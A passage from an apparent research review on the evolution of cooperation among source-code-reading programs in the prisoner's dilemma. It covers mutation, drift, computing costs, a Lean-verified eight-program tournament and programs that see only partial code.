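| 10,000 | 0.9 | 97.9 | 0.1 | 94.3 |

When reading is free, a larger population protects FairBots because drift is weaker. When reading is costly, CooperateBot spreads by selection, which works as well in a large population as in a small one. A larger population also makes it harder for FairBots to replace DefectBots, because they earn more than DefectBots only once drift has raised their number to 3 among 100 players, 16 among 1,000 or 151 among 10,000. The chance that a single FairBot mutant takes over falls from 8.5% with 100 players to 1.8% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

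This dependence on population size helps explain an earlier result for repeated games. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that a finite population could spend almost all its time on tit for tat, even though "always defect" was the only strict Nash equilibrium. According to van Veelen and García, a lower cost and a smaller population favour tit for tat over defection.

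They also describe a way round the barrier. If costs are very low, a more complex strategy that still always defects against the residents and itself is almost neutral, so it can spread by drift. Some such strategies make it easier for a cooperative mutant to invade. In the program game, one example would be a program that cooperates only if its opponent's text is exactly FairBot's. Among DefectBots, this program loses only the small cost of comparing texts. A FairBot mutant scores 2 against each copy of the program, so the copies count towards the share that FairBot needs.

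### What a steady supply of mutants changes

The table assumes mutations are very rare. More frequent mutation can keep PrudentBots and CooperateBots from disappearing, which can stop the swings. Mobilia found that in the symmetrical rock-paper-scissors game, the population becomes steady if mutation among all three strategies is equal and frequent enough. At lower rates, the population settles into a regular cycle instead of swinging ever more widely.

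The balance of FairBot, CooperateBot and PrudentBot needs very little mutation to become stable. Suppose that each program turns into each of the others at a rate μ, measured on a time scale on which a program that earns 1 more than average grows at rate 1. Small disturbances then die out if μ is greater than about

c\*² × p\*² × (2R − T − S) / (c\* + p\*),

which is 0.0000045 for the costs used here. FairBots are so common that even a tiny mutation rate adds noticeably to the small numbers of the other two programs.

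Ending defection takes a higher mutation rate, though still a low one. In a population of DefectBots, selection removes FairBot and PrudentBot mutants slowly because they lose only the cost of reading. If μ is above about 0.00009, new mutants arrive faster than selection removes them, and their combined share grows until FairBot spreads by itself. At μ = 0.0001, the population settles at about 97% FairBot, 2% CooperateBot and 1% PrudentBot, with DefectBot below 0.01%.

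So the high figures for defection in large populations apply only when mutation is extremely rare. But if DefectBot rarely mutates into FairBot or PrudentBot, the barrier to escaping defection can remain even when other mutations are common.

Uneven mutation can still sustain cooperation that already exists. Toupo and colleagues modeled unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit for tat, allowing only one strategy to mutate into one other in each version of the model. All six possible mutations produced stable cycles for some combinations of cost and mutation rate, including arbitrarily small ones. In one example, where tit for tat had a cost of 0.04 and 8% of defectors' offspring became unconditional cooperators, defectors were nearly absent except for brief spikes.

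Whether a population reached such a cycle could depend on where it started. When the only mutation was from tit for tat or from defectors to unconditional cooperators, a population that started close to full defection stayed there. When every strategy could mutate into every other, the cycle was the only long-run outcome for some costs and mutation rates. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, also found stable cycles in rock-paper-scissors under many mutation patterns, but did not prove that every pattern produces them.

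### Charging for computing time

A fixed penalty for each program is a simplification. Readers of the 2018 post suggested basing the penalty on the length of the proof or the time needed to find it. A program would then receive a smaller penalty for reading a simple opponent such as CooperateBot. The readers also pointed out that programs could save the results of earlier searches, which would reduce the penalty.

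*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) had already made payoffs depend on running time. It multiplies a program's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the technology of the time. At that value, a search of about 15 billion steps would reduce a payoff of 2 by 0.03.

Fortnow proved that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The programs in the proof compare texts, as CliqueBot does, and punish any opponent whose text differs from their own. A player could save time by leaving out the comparison, but the altered program would no longer match and so would lose the other's cooperation. For the same reason, CooperateBot still can't invade a population of CliqueBots when reading has a modest cost. If comparing texts costs k, CliqueBots earn 2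 − k from each other and any mutant earns at most 0, so the population is stable as long as k is below 2.

A program can gain by computing less if its opponent doesn't punish it for doing so. Fortnow describes a game in which one player can never earn more than 1 and has a move that always earns 1. That player does better by making this move immediately than by running a long program, which rules out some outcomes that would otherwise be possible. Similarly, CooperateBot can cooperate with FairBots without reading their code, because they check only that it cooperates.

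Charging for time can also raise the barrier around defection. DupocBot stops searching as soon as it finds a proof, but against DefectBot it has to try every string up to its length limit. Let f be the cost of a successful search and e the cost of a failed one. DupocBots then spread among DefectBots only if their share exceeds

e / (R − P + e − f).

If a successful search costs 0.03 and a failed one costs 0.3, the threshold is about 13%, compared with 1.5% if both cost 0.03.

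Fortnow's rule multiplies payoffs by a discount, so it doesn't change a mutual-defection payoff of 0. A failed search then doesn't lower a program's payoff, and the barrier disappears. In Fortnow's own prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1, so a program whose search fails gets less than DefectBot.

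## Strategies that see only past moves

Conditional cooperators also drift towards unconditional cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can't read each other's code and react only to earlier moves. Comparing the two games can show which effects come from reading code and which happen to any conditional cooperator under mutation and selection.

### Tit for tat

In the repeated game, the same two players play several rounds. If both knew which round was last, they would defect in it because nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore usually assume that after each round another follows with probability δ, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

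Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which each game lasted 200 rounds. The table shows the average payoff per round to the strategy on the left when δ = 0.75, which makes games last four rounds on average.

| | against tit for tat | against always cooperate | against always defect |
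|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |

A rare defector does badly among tit-for-tat players, but an unconditional cooperator earns the same as they do and can spread by drift. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 5/9 of the population, defectors can invade. Imhof and colleagues found that finite populations cycle from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

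### Every equilibrium has a way out

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proved that if another round is likely enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness as tit for tat. A neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

Such mutants exist because two copies of a strategy produce only one sequence of moves when they meet, so their instructions for all other sequences go unused. A mutant can change those unused instructions without changing its payoff. For example, unconditional cooperation differs from tit for tat only in its response to a defection, which never comes up while everyone cooperates. If a mutant's change rewards some departure from the usual moves, a second mutant that departs in that way will profit.

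Defection can also be invaded indirectly. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent, so among defectors it always defects and earns the same payoff as they do. A second mutant, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent, can then establish cooperation with suspicious tit for tat. With the table's payoffs, this second mutant spreads once suspicious tit for tat exceeds about 26% of the population.

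In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) stress that the theorem covers any rule that assigns a move to every possible history of moves, including any such rule a Turing machine could compute. The theorem doesn't apply to programs that read each other's code, because their moves can depend on more than the history.

### Weaker kinds of stability

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton had concluded that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable, which seems to conflict with Boyd and Lorberbaum's result that no pure strategy is. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, distinguished the kinds of stability involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets out the competing conditions. Three of them differ only in what they require when a mutant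 earns as much against residents as residents earn from each other:

- Maynard Smith requires the resident to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.
- Bendor and Swistak require it to do at least as well.
- Boyd and Lorberbaum require the resident to do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy.

Tit for tat meets only Bendor and Swistak's condition. It fails Maynard Smith's because tit for tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same payoff against themselves and each other. It fails Boyd and Lorberbaum's because an unconditional cooperator does better against suspicious tit for tat. When δ = 0.75, the cooperator earns 1.25 per round, while tit for tat earns 0.71 because it and suspicious tit for tat take turns exploiting each other.

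Infinitely many strategies meet Bendor and Swistak's condition, including unconditional defection, so the condition doesn't favour cooperation. But stable strategies differ in how large an invasion they can withstand. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), Bendor and Swistak found that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account was false, but that conditional cooperators that retaliate do withstand larger invasions. In the example above, tit for tat keeps defectors out until they exceed 5/6 of the population, while defectors keep tit for tat out only until it exceeds 1/6.

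A strategy with this kind of stability can still be invaded indirectly, because drift in a finite population can make neutral mutants too numerous to count as a small invasion.

### Simulations with unlimited strategies

García and van Veelen simulated strategies written as finite automata to see whether evolving populations follow such paths. A finite automaton is a list of states, each of which specifies a move and which state comes next if the opponent cooperates or defects. Unconditional defection needs one state and tit for tat needs two. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or change a transition between states.

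The automata could have any number of states, and a series of mutations could turn any automaton into any other. Finite automata can also approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes. García and van Veelen balanced the addition and deletion of states so that the automata didn't grow indefinitely, but only to keep the computing time manageable.

In each generation, players met in random pairs for one repeated game, and each member of the next generation copied a player chosen with probability proportional to payoff. The simulations used 512 or 1,024 players, δ = 0.75 and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000 per player. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each 1 higher than the payoffs used here.

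Cooperation, measured by the average payoff, repeatedly rose and collapsed. To trace the causes, García and van Veelen recorded which strategies made up at least 90% of the population. They then checked whether each of these strategies was an equilibrium by computing the best possible reply to it. *In and out of equilibrium I* reports that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in populations of more than 500 players, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

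*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012), which also allowed every finite automaton as a mutant, found that the cycles spend substantially more time in defection than in cooperation. Cooperation became common once the model included a little assortment, meaning that players met others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance.

### Why mutation matters more than sophistication

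García and van Veelen conclude that levels of cooperation depend more on how mutation explores the possible strategies than on how sophisticated those strategies are. They argue that more complex strategies can't escape the cycles, because the theorem covers them too. The theorem rules out a permanent winner, but complexity could still affect how long cooperation lasts between collapses.

More direct evidence that the pattern of mutation matters comes from *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012), which compared two mutation patterns using the same game and eight strategies. Each strategy consisted of three instructions: what to do first, what to do after the opponent cooperates, and what to do after the opponent defects.

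When every strategy could mutate into every other with equal probability, tit for tat was the most common strategy across a wide range of selection strengths. When a mutation could change only one instruction, unconditional defection overtook tit for tat at a much lower strength of selection, and the population spent less time cooperating.

Tit for tat is one change away from unconditional cooperation but two away from unconditional defection. A single change can therefore turn tit for tat into the unconditional cooperator that leads to its downfall, but can't turn a defector into tit for tat. Edits to source code may create a similar imbalance between FairBot and DefectBot.

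### How moderate mutation helps cooperation

The mutation rate also affects cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* reports simulations in which players either imitated others or, with probability u, picked a strategy at random. Each strategy's probability of cooperating could take any value and depended only on the opponent's last move.

With u = 1 there was no selection, and players cooperated half the time. As u fell, cooperation first dropped towards zero, then jumped to nearly 100%, and dropped towards zero again at about u = 0.0001. With 100 players, cooperation was highest when u was between 0.01 and 0.03, or one to three random choices per generation, although these values depended on the payoffs.

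A smaller model with only three strategies helps explain the high levels of cooperation at moderate rates. It included unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. Mutation helped cooperation in two ways:

- Generous tit for tat does better than defection only once it has enough copies. Mutation kept supplying copies, which made it easier to reach that number.
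- When most players cooperated, mutation kept supplying a few defectors. Unconditional cooperators then earned less than generous tit for tat, so they could no longer spread by drift.

In one example, where a cooperator gave up 70% of what the other player gained, about 90% of moves were cooperative when the mutation rate u was between about 0.025 and 0.06. Below about 0.004, almost everyone defected almost all the time. Replacing unconditional cooperation with a second copy of unconditional defection produced high cooperation at all sufficiently low mutation rates. This is good evidence that drift towards unconditional cooperators caused the collapse of cooperation.

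These results are compatible with the theorem on indirect invasion, which shows that a population can leave cooperation but not how often it does. García and van Veelen used a mutation rate at least 100 times lower than the best rates for 100 players. Their mutations were also small changes to existing automata, which probably reintroduce conditional cooperators among defectors less often than choosing strategies at random does. Mutation can still help despite such a bias, as moderate rates did in the three-strategy model when mutations favoured unconditional defection.

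### What reading the code changes

Conditional cooperators that read their opponent's code avoid losing the first round to defectors. Tit for tat sees only past moves, so it gets the sucker's payoff once from every defector it meets, while FairBot never does. In the four-round game, tit for tat has to make up more than 1/6 of a population otherwise made up of defectors before selection can spread it, whereas FairBot can spread as soon as there is a second copy for it to meet.

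This difference has a large effect in the rare-mutation model used for FairBot. With 100 players, β = 1 and payoffs averaged per round, a single tit for tat mutant has about a 0.5% chance of replacing unconditional defectors, while FairBot has about a 10% chance against DefectBot. If all mutations are equally common, unconditional defection is the resident strategy 66% of the time, compared with 9% for DefectBot in the program game. Reading code helps less in longer games because the first round matters less. With 100 rounds on average, tit for tat's chance rises to nearly 10%, and unconditional defection is resident about 9% of the time.

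A program that reads code can also detect mutants that have not yet behaved differently. While everyone cooperates, tit for tat can't distinguish its own copies from unconditional cooperators or from a mutant that will start defecting in the tenth round. PrudentBot can identify CooperateBot from its code even if the population has no DefectBot for CooperateBot to cooperate with.

A player who sees only moves has to defect to find out how an opponent responds to defection. In the four-round game, a player who defects in the first round against tit for tat and then cooperates lowers its average payoff from 2 to about 1.69. A player can also learn the opponent's response by defecting accidentally. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after receiving T or R and switches after P or S. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting. It therefore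 exploits unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does, but unlike PrudentBot it also cooperates with an unconditional defector every other round.

Finally, reading source code makes a strictly stable clique possible. Players in a repeated game could use a sequence of opening moves as a password, but a mutant could make the same moves and differ only in its idle instructions. CliqueBot also compares those instructions, so no mutant ties with it, and it meets all three stability conditions above.

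Programs that judge opponents by behaviour keep much of tit for tat's weakness. In the repeated game, a mutation that changes only the response to moves nobody makes has no effect on payoffs. In the program game, the same is true of a mutation that changes only the response to absent opponents, if the resident programs don't check that response.

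## An experiment with eight programs whose match results are proved

The calculations so far followed only a few programs at a time. Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs and proved the result of almost every match between them before running replicator dynamics. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation. But most of the final populations still contained programs that others can exploit, and the model had no mutation or chance events to bring the exploiters back.

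### The eight programs

Some of the programs come from a 2013 tournament. Four of them simulate their opponent against a simpler program and base their move on the result.

- CooperateBot always cooperates.
- DefectBot always defects.
- TitForTatBot simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Despite its name, it uses no record of past games.
- DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does.
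- OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against opponents that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with an auxiliary program called MirrorBot, which copies what its opponent does against it.
- DupocBot, the FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates.
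- CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left. Asterisks mark the two pairs whose results depend on an unsolved problem.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
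| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1\* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1\* | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3\* | 0 | 3\* | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Some of these rules work badly. DBot cooperates with DefectBot because DefectBot defects against copies of itself. OBot rewards opponents for cooperating with a defector, and among these eight programs it cooperates only with CooperateBot. A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* wondered why anyone would submit an entry with OBot's rule.

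In this table, DupocBot earns 1 more than TitForTatBot against OBot and against CupodBot, and the same against every other program. DupocBot therefore weakly dominates TitForTatBot, but the two tie whenever OBot and CupodBot are both absent.

### Proving the results in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues produced this table by proving what each program does rather than running the programs, because DupocBot and CupodBot would take impractically long to search all the possible proofs. The researchers checked their own proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They built on *Foundation*, a Lean library of mathematical logic that already contained Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

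They used three main methods:

- The programs' proof system proves only true statements, so a search for a proof of something false fails whatever its length limit. This shows that DupocBot defects against DefectBot.
- Any statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof. This shows that DupocBot can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, provided its length limit is large enough.
- Critch's version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs settles matches such as DupocBot against its own copy.

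The second and third methods don't show how large the limit has to be, so the payoff table applies to a population of programs that all have the same, sufficiently large limit. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for two DupocBots as an open problem. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

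The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of the code, but the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. A reader who trusts Lean and the *Foundation* library needs to check only ten further definitions to know what the theorems mean.

About 96,000 of the lines support one step in the third method. This step requires that if a statement has a proof of a given length, the system can also prove, without using too many symbols, that such a proof exists. Critch's version of Löb's theorem assumed that the length of the second proof grows in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

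An earlier formalisation, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and the 45 pairings among them. It included an automated system that turned plain-language descriptions into verified theorems and proved 40 of the 45 results again by itself.

Checking the proofs also exposed a mistake in earlier work. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone once its limit on proof length is large enough. If the program found a proof of the sentence, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof and defects.

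### Why DupocBot exploits CupodBot

CupodBot never exploits an opponent, because it defects only when it has proved that the opponent defects. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when CupodBot plays DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by using a proof system whose axioms treat the symbols for cooperation and defection identically. If one swaps the two symbols throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The argument then goes as follows:

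1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the symbols turns one statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate even though CupodBot had proved that it defects. This is impossible because the system proves only true statements.
3. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and they earn 3 and −1.

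This holds for every length limit. CupodBot therefore does badly against DupocBot as well as against its own copies.

### The two unsettled matches

The eight programs form 36 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. Lean verified definite results for 34 of them. The other two are DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot.

DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which it does only because its proof search fails. To cooperate with DBot, DupocBot would need to find a proof, within its length limit, that a search with the same limit fails. It faces the same difficulty against EBot. TitForTatBot is easier for DupocBot to analyse because TitForTatBot's cooperation depends on a search that succeeds, the one DupocBot makes against CooperateBot.

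Finding the missing proof within the limit would settle the question about short consistency proofs that also affects PrudentBot. Proofs of polynomial length exist, but Pavel Pudlák, in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), expects Gödel's incompleteness to have some counterpart for proofs of limited length.

Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main analysis that DupocBot doesn't find the proof, so it exploits both DBot and EBot, as the table shows. They also repeat the analysis assuming that it does, in which case both players cooperate in each of these matches and earn 2 each.

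### Three groups of equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs two designers would submit if each had to choose from these eight and could choose at random. The 21 extreme equilibria they found, the corner points from which one can construct all the others, fall into three groups.

**Full cooperation.** Sixteen of the extreme equilibria give both players a payoff of 2. Each player uses one of four strategies, and any of the four can be paired with any other:

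| CooperateBot | TitForTatBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in all four, and its probability in each is at least 1/9. Its probability is therefore at least 1/9 in any mixture of the four, and so in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

In one equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. They both cooperate in 11/18 of their matches and each earn 3/2 on average.

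**Full defection.** The last four extreme equilibria give both players 0. Each player either always submits DefectBot or submits DefectBot with probability 2/3 and OBot with probability 1/3. If a player submitted OBot more often than that, the other player would do better with CooperateBot, which earns 2 from OBot and loses 1 to DefectBot.

Like FairBot, DupocBot can spread in a population at full defection. It can also spread in the partially cooperative mixture. It earns 3/2 against that mixture, the same as the residents, but it earns 2 against its own copies, while the residents average only 5/6 against it. The mixture therefore fails Maynard Smith's test.

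### Which equilibrium a population reaches

To see which outcome selection favours, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mixture of the eight programs equally likely, and ran replicator dynamics until each settled. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, so the 95% confidence interval for the chance of that outcome is 99.6% to 100%. The table shows which programs remained with a share of at least one in a million.

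| Programs remaining | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot | 955 |
| TitForTatBot and DupocBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

DupocBot survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. TitForTatBot survived in 985 populations even though it is weakly dominated. DupocBot had no advantage over it once OBot and CupodBot had disappeared.

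Removing CupodBot did not change the result. Adding two "troll" programs reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. One troll defects only against CupodBot and the other only against DupocBot. Each identifies its target by matching the exact text of the target's source code.

The second troll cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 from it and DupocBot earns 0. This troll starts with a tenth of the population on average, whereas Levine and Pesendorfer dismissed such helper programs as too short-lived to matter.

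Duclaux and colleagues then added two more programs, one of which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This program makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but the troll doesn't recognise it. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation again, and this program survived in all of them. A second conditional cooperator with different code can therefore protect cooperation from an attack on the first.

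### When DupocBot becomes extremely rare

Under the opposite assumption about the two unsettled matches, 959 of the 1,000 populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still in full defection when the longest runs ended, after a billion units of time. One likely reason is that DefectBot still earns 3 from DBot, while DupocBot now earns 2 instead of 3.

These 41 populations may not have settled permanently. When DupocBot's share f is tiny and almost everyone else defects, f grows at a rate of about 2f², so DupocBot takes about 1/(2f) units of time to become common. To stay rare for a billion units, its share must have fallen to about one in two billion or less. A real population of a million players would have lost its last DupocBot long before the share fell that low.

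The same applies to the 23 populations that were still in full defection after the trolls were added. In both cases, defection would probably last longer than it does in the model.

### Which final populations a mutant could invade

Random starting mixtures also differ from the usual evolutionary setting, in which a mutant appears in an established population. With eight programs, the chance that any one of them starts with more than 90% of the population is less than one in a million. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the surviving programs resist programs that appear later.

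Suppose the population contains only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, in shares c, t and f. In the payoff table, all three earn 2 against each other, so a rare mutant spreads if it earns more than 2.

| Mutant | Average payoff | Spreads if |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3c | c > 2/3 |
| DBot or EBot | 4c − 1 | c > 3/4 |
| OBot | 2c + 3t | t > 2f |
| CupodBot | 2 − 3f | never |

DefectBot has the same two-thirds threshold as in a population of FairBots and CooperateBots. OBot exploits TitForTatBot, which cooperates with it because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but DupocBot does not cooperate with it. OBot therefore has a new condition: it can spread once there are more than two TitForTatBots for every DupocBot, even if the population contains no CooperateBots.

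Under these conditions, CooperateBot can make up at most two-thirds of the population, and at least a third of the rest must be DupocBot. This is why DupocBot's minimum share in the cooperative equilibria is 1/9.

Neither DefectBot nor OBot could invade any of the experiment's final populations. Both were still present in minute amounts, so they would have spread if they could. But selection doesn't hold a population at any particular mixture of the three survivors, so neutral drift could carry it to a mixture that DefectBot or OBot can invade. DefectBot can invade one-ninth of all possible mixtures of the three, and OBot can invade one-third. A few mixtures are open to both, so about 41% are open to at least one.

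Some of the populations were probably close to a boundary. The population with the lowest share of DupocBot (15%) must have contained 54–67% CooperateBot and 18–30% TitForTatBot to resist both mutants.

Under the opposite assumption about the unsettled matches, DBot and EBot earn 2 from DupocBot instead of losing 1 to it, and they can spread whenever c > 3t. These payoffs rule out about a quarter of the mixtures in the group of fully cooperative equilibria, although Duclaux and colleagues describe the group as unchanged. For example, a mixture of two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third DupocBot is no longer an equilibrium, because EBot would earn 8/3 against it.

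### How OBot can prepare the way for DefectBot

OBot can't dominate a population for long, since two OBots defect against each other, but it can do lasting damage by changing the proportions of the other programs. Against OBot, CooperateBot earns 2, DupocBot earns 0 and TitForTatBot loses 1, so CooperateBot's share grows relative to the other two while OBot is common.

Suppose drift has produced a population with 40% CooperateBot, 45% TitForTatBot and 15% DupocBot, and a few OBots appear. Under replicator dynamics, the OBots spread at the expense of TitForTatBot and then decline, leaving about 87% CooperateBot, 7% TitForTatBot and 6% DupocBot. DefectBot can invade this population, though it could not have invaded the original one.

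In a large population, the resulting collapse is temporary. TitForTatBot and DupocBot earn the same as FairBot against DefectBot, CooperateBot and each other, so they recover as FairBot does. If OBot is absent by then, they end with about 80% of the population between them.

### Adding mutation and chance

The rare-mutation calculation used for FairBot can also show how often such sequences would occur. The table gives the percentage of time each program is the resident under each of the two assumptions about the unsettled matches. The calculation uses 100 players and β = 1, and mutations among all eight programs are equally common.

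| | DupocBot doesn't find the proof | DupocBot finds the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 86 | 71 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 8 |
| TitForTatBot | 3 | 6 |
| OBot | 3 | 7 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| EBot | 1 | 3 |
| DBot and CupodBot | under 1 | under 1 |

DupocBot remains the most common resident by far, but cooperation no longer lasts indefinitely. If DupocBot doesn't find the proof, it now has two neutral mutants, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, whereas FairBot had only one in the original calculation. A DupocBot population therefore lasts about 50 time units on average instead of 100.

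If TitForTatBot takes over by drift, the next resident is OBot about 97% of the time. CooperateBot usually replaces OBot, and then DefectBot, DBot and EBot are about equally likely to replace CooperateBot. The population spends about 8% of its time with a resident that defects against its own copies. That share rises to 16% if DupocBot finds the proof, partly because EBot can then also replace DupocBot by drift.

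These figures depend on which programs can appear. The library leaves out CliqueBot, which would probably take over permanently in the end. It also leaves out PrudentBot, although Duclaux and colleagues worked out PrudentBot's matches separately. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other, because TitForTatBot defects against any opponent that defects against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does.

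TitForTatBot therefore protects CooperateBot from programs that would otherwise remove it. In a population of FairBots, PrudentBot spreads if there are any CooperateBots. In a mixture of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, PrudentBot earns 3c + 2f if it can find the proofs it needs, so it spreads only when CooperateBots outnumber TitForTatBots by more than two to one.

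## Programs that see only part of each other's code

In the experiment with eight programs, each program could read all of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues repeated it with programs that received only partial information. Cooperation disappeared almost completely once the quality of the information fell below a certain level, rather than fading gradually as the information got worse.

### Acting on a guess about the opponent

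In the new model, a program receives a probability distribution over the eight programs instead of its opponent's code. The distribution represents a belief about which program it is facing. A fixed rule, which Duclaux and colleagues call a transparency map, turns the opponent's code into this distribution. If the map gives the actual opponent a probability of 1, the programs have full information. If every opponent produces the same distribution, the distribution gives no information about the opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

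Each program works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate if it were certain that candidate was its opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a caution level between 0 and 1. For example, suppose DupocBot receives a distribution over opponents of 0.5 DupocBot, 0.3 CooperateBot and 0.2 DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9.

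DupocBot can therefore now be exploited. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the candidates, and the actual opponent might be one that DupocBot would have defected against if it had seen all the code. If the opponent in the example is DefectBot, DupocBot earns −1 at a caution level of 0.8.

### Changes that the opponent can't see

Suppose each program consists of a public file, which opponents can read, and a private line that can override it. Residents cooperate with any program that has the same public file, so they earn 2 from each other. A mutant that keeps the public file but adds a private instruction to defect earns 3 from every resident, because residents can read only the public file.

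Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit and any information that program might receive, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes whichever move the player prefers. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game.

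In any proposed equilibrium, the proof replaces one player's program with a lookalike that makes the best reply to the opponent's move. The opponent receives the same information as before, so it makes the same move. The player therefore gains from the switch unless its original move was already a best reply. Mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which both moves are best replies. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium under every transparency map because they ignore the information they receive.

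With two possible moves, the condition requires at least two programs to share each signal, so it fails if every program produces a different one. Duclaux and colleagues mention testing as a practical case. If opponents can see only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, its designer can change its behaviour on all other inputs unnoticed. Such tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

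A hidden change of this kind removes the protection that conditional cooperators get from reading code. The hidden defector spreads among them as DefectBot does among CooperateBots, with the same 64% chance of taking over a population of 100.

Imperfect detection can stop hidden defectors from spreading. Suppose residents detect a hidden defector with probability q, defect when they do, and never mistake each other for defectors. A rare hidden defector then earns 3(1 − q) on average, while residents earn 2, so it spreads only if q is below 1/3. For other payoffs, the limit is (T − R)/(T − P).

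When q is above 1/3, residents do better as long as hidden defectors make up less than

(3q − 1) / (2q)

of the population, which is 50% at q = 0.5 and about 94% at q = 0.9. But detection errors also make defection harder to leave. At q = 0.9, the conditional cooperators can spread among hidden defectors only once they exceed about 6% of the population, because each undetected defector costs them 1. FairBot faced no such barrier when it could read everything.

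### A sharp threshold

Duclaux and colleagues built two kinds of signal to vary how much information the programs had about their opponents. Both give the actual opponent the highest probability and give other programs lower probabilities the more they differ from it.

- **Behavioural signals** count how many of the eight programs two candidates treat differently.
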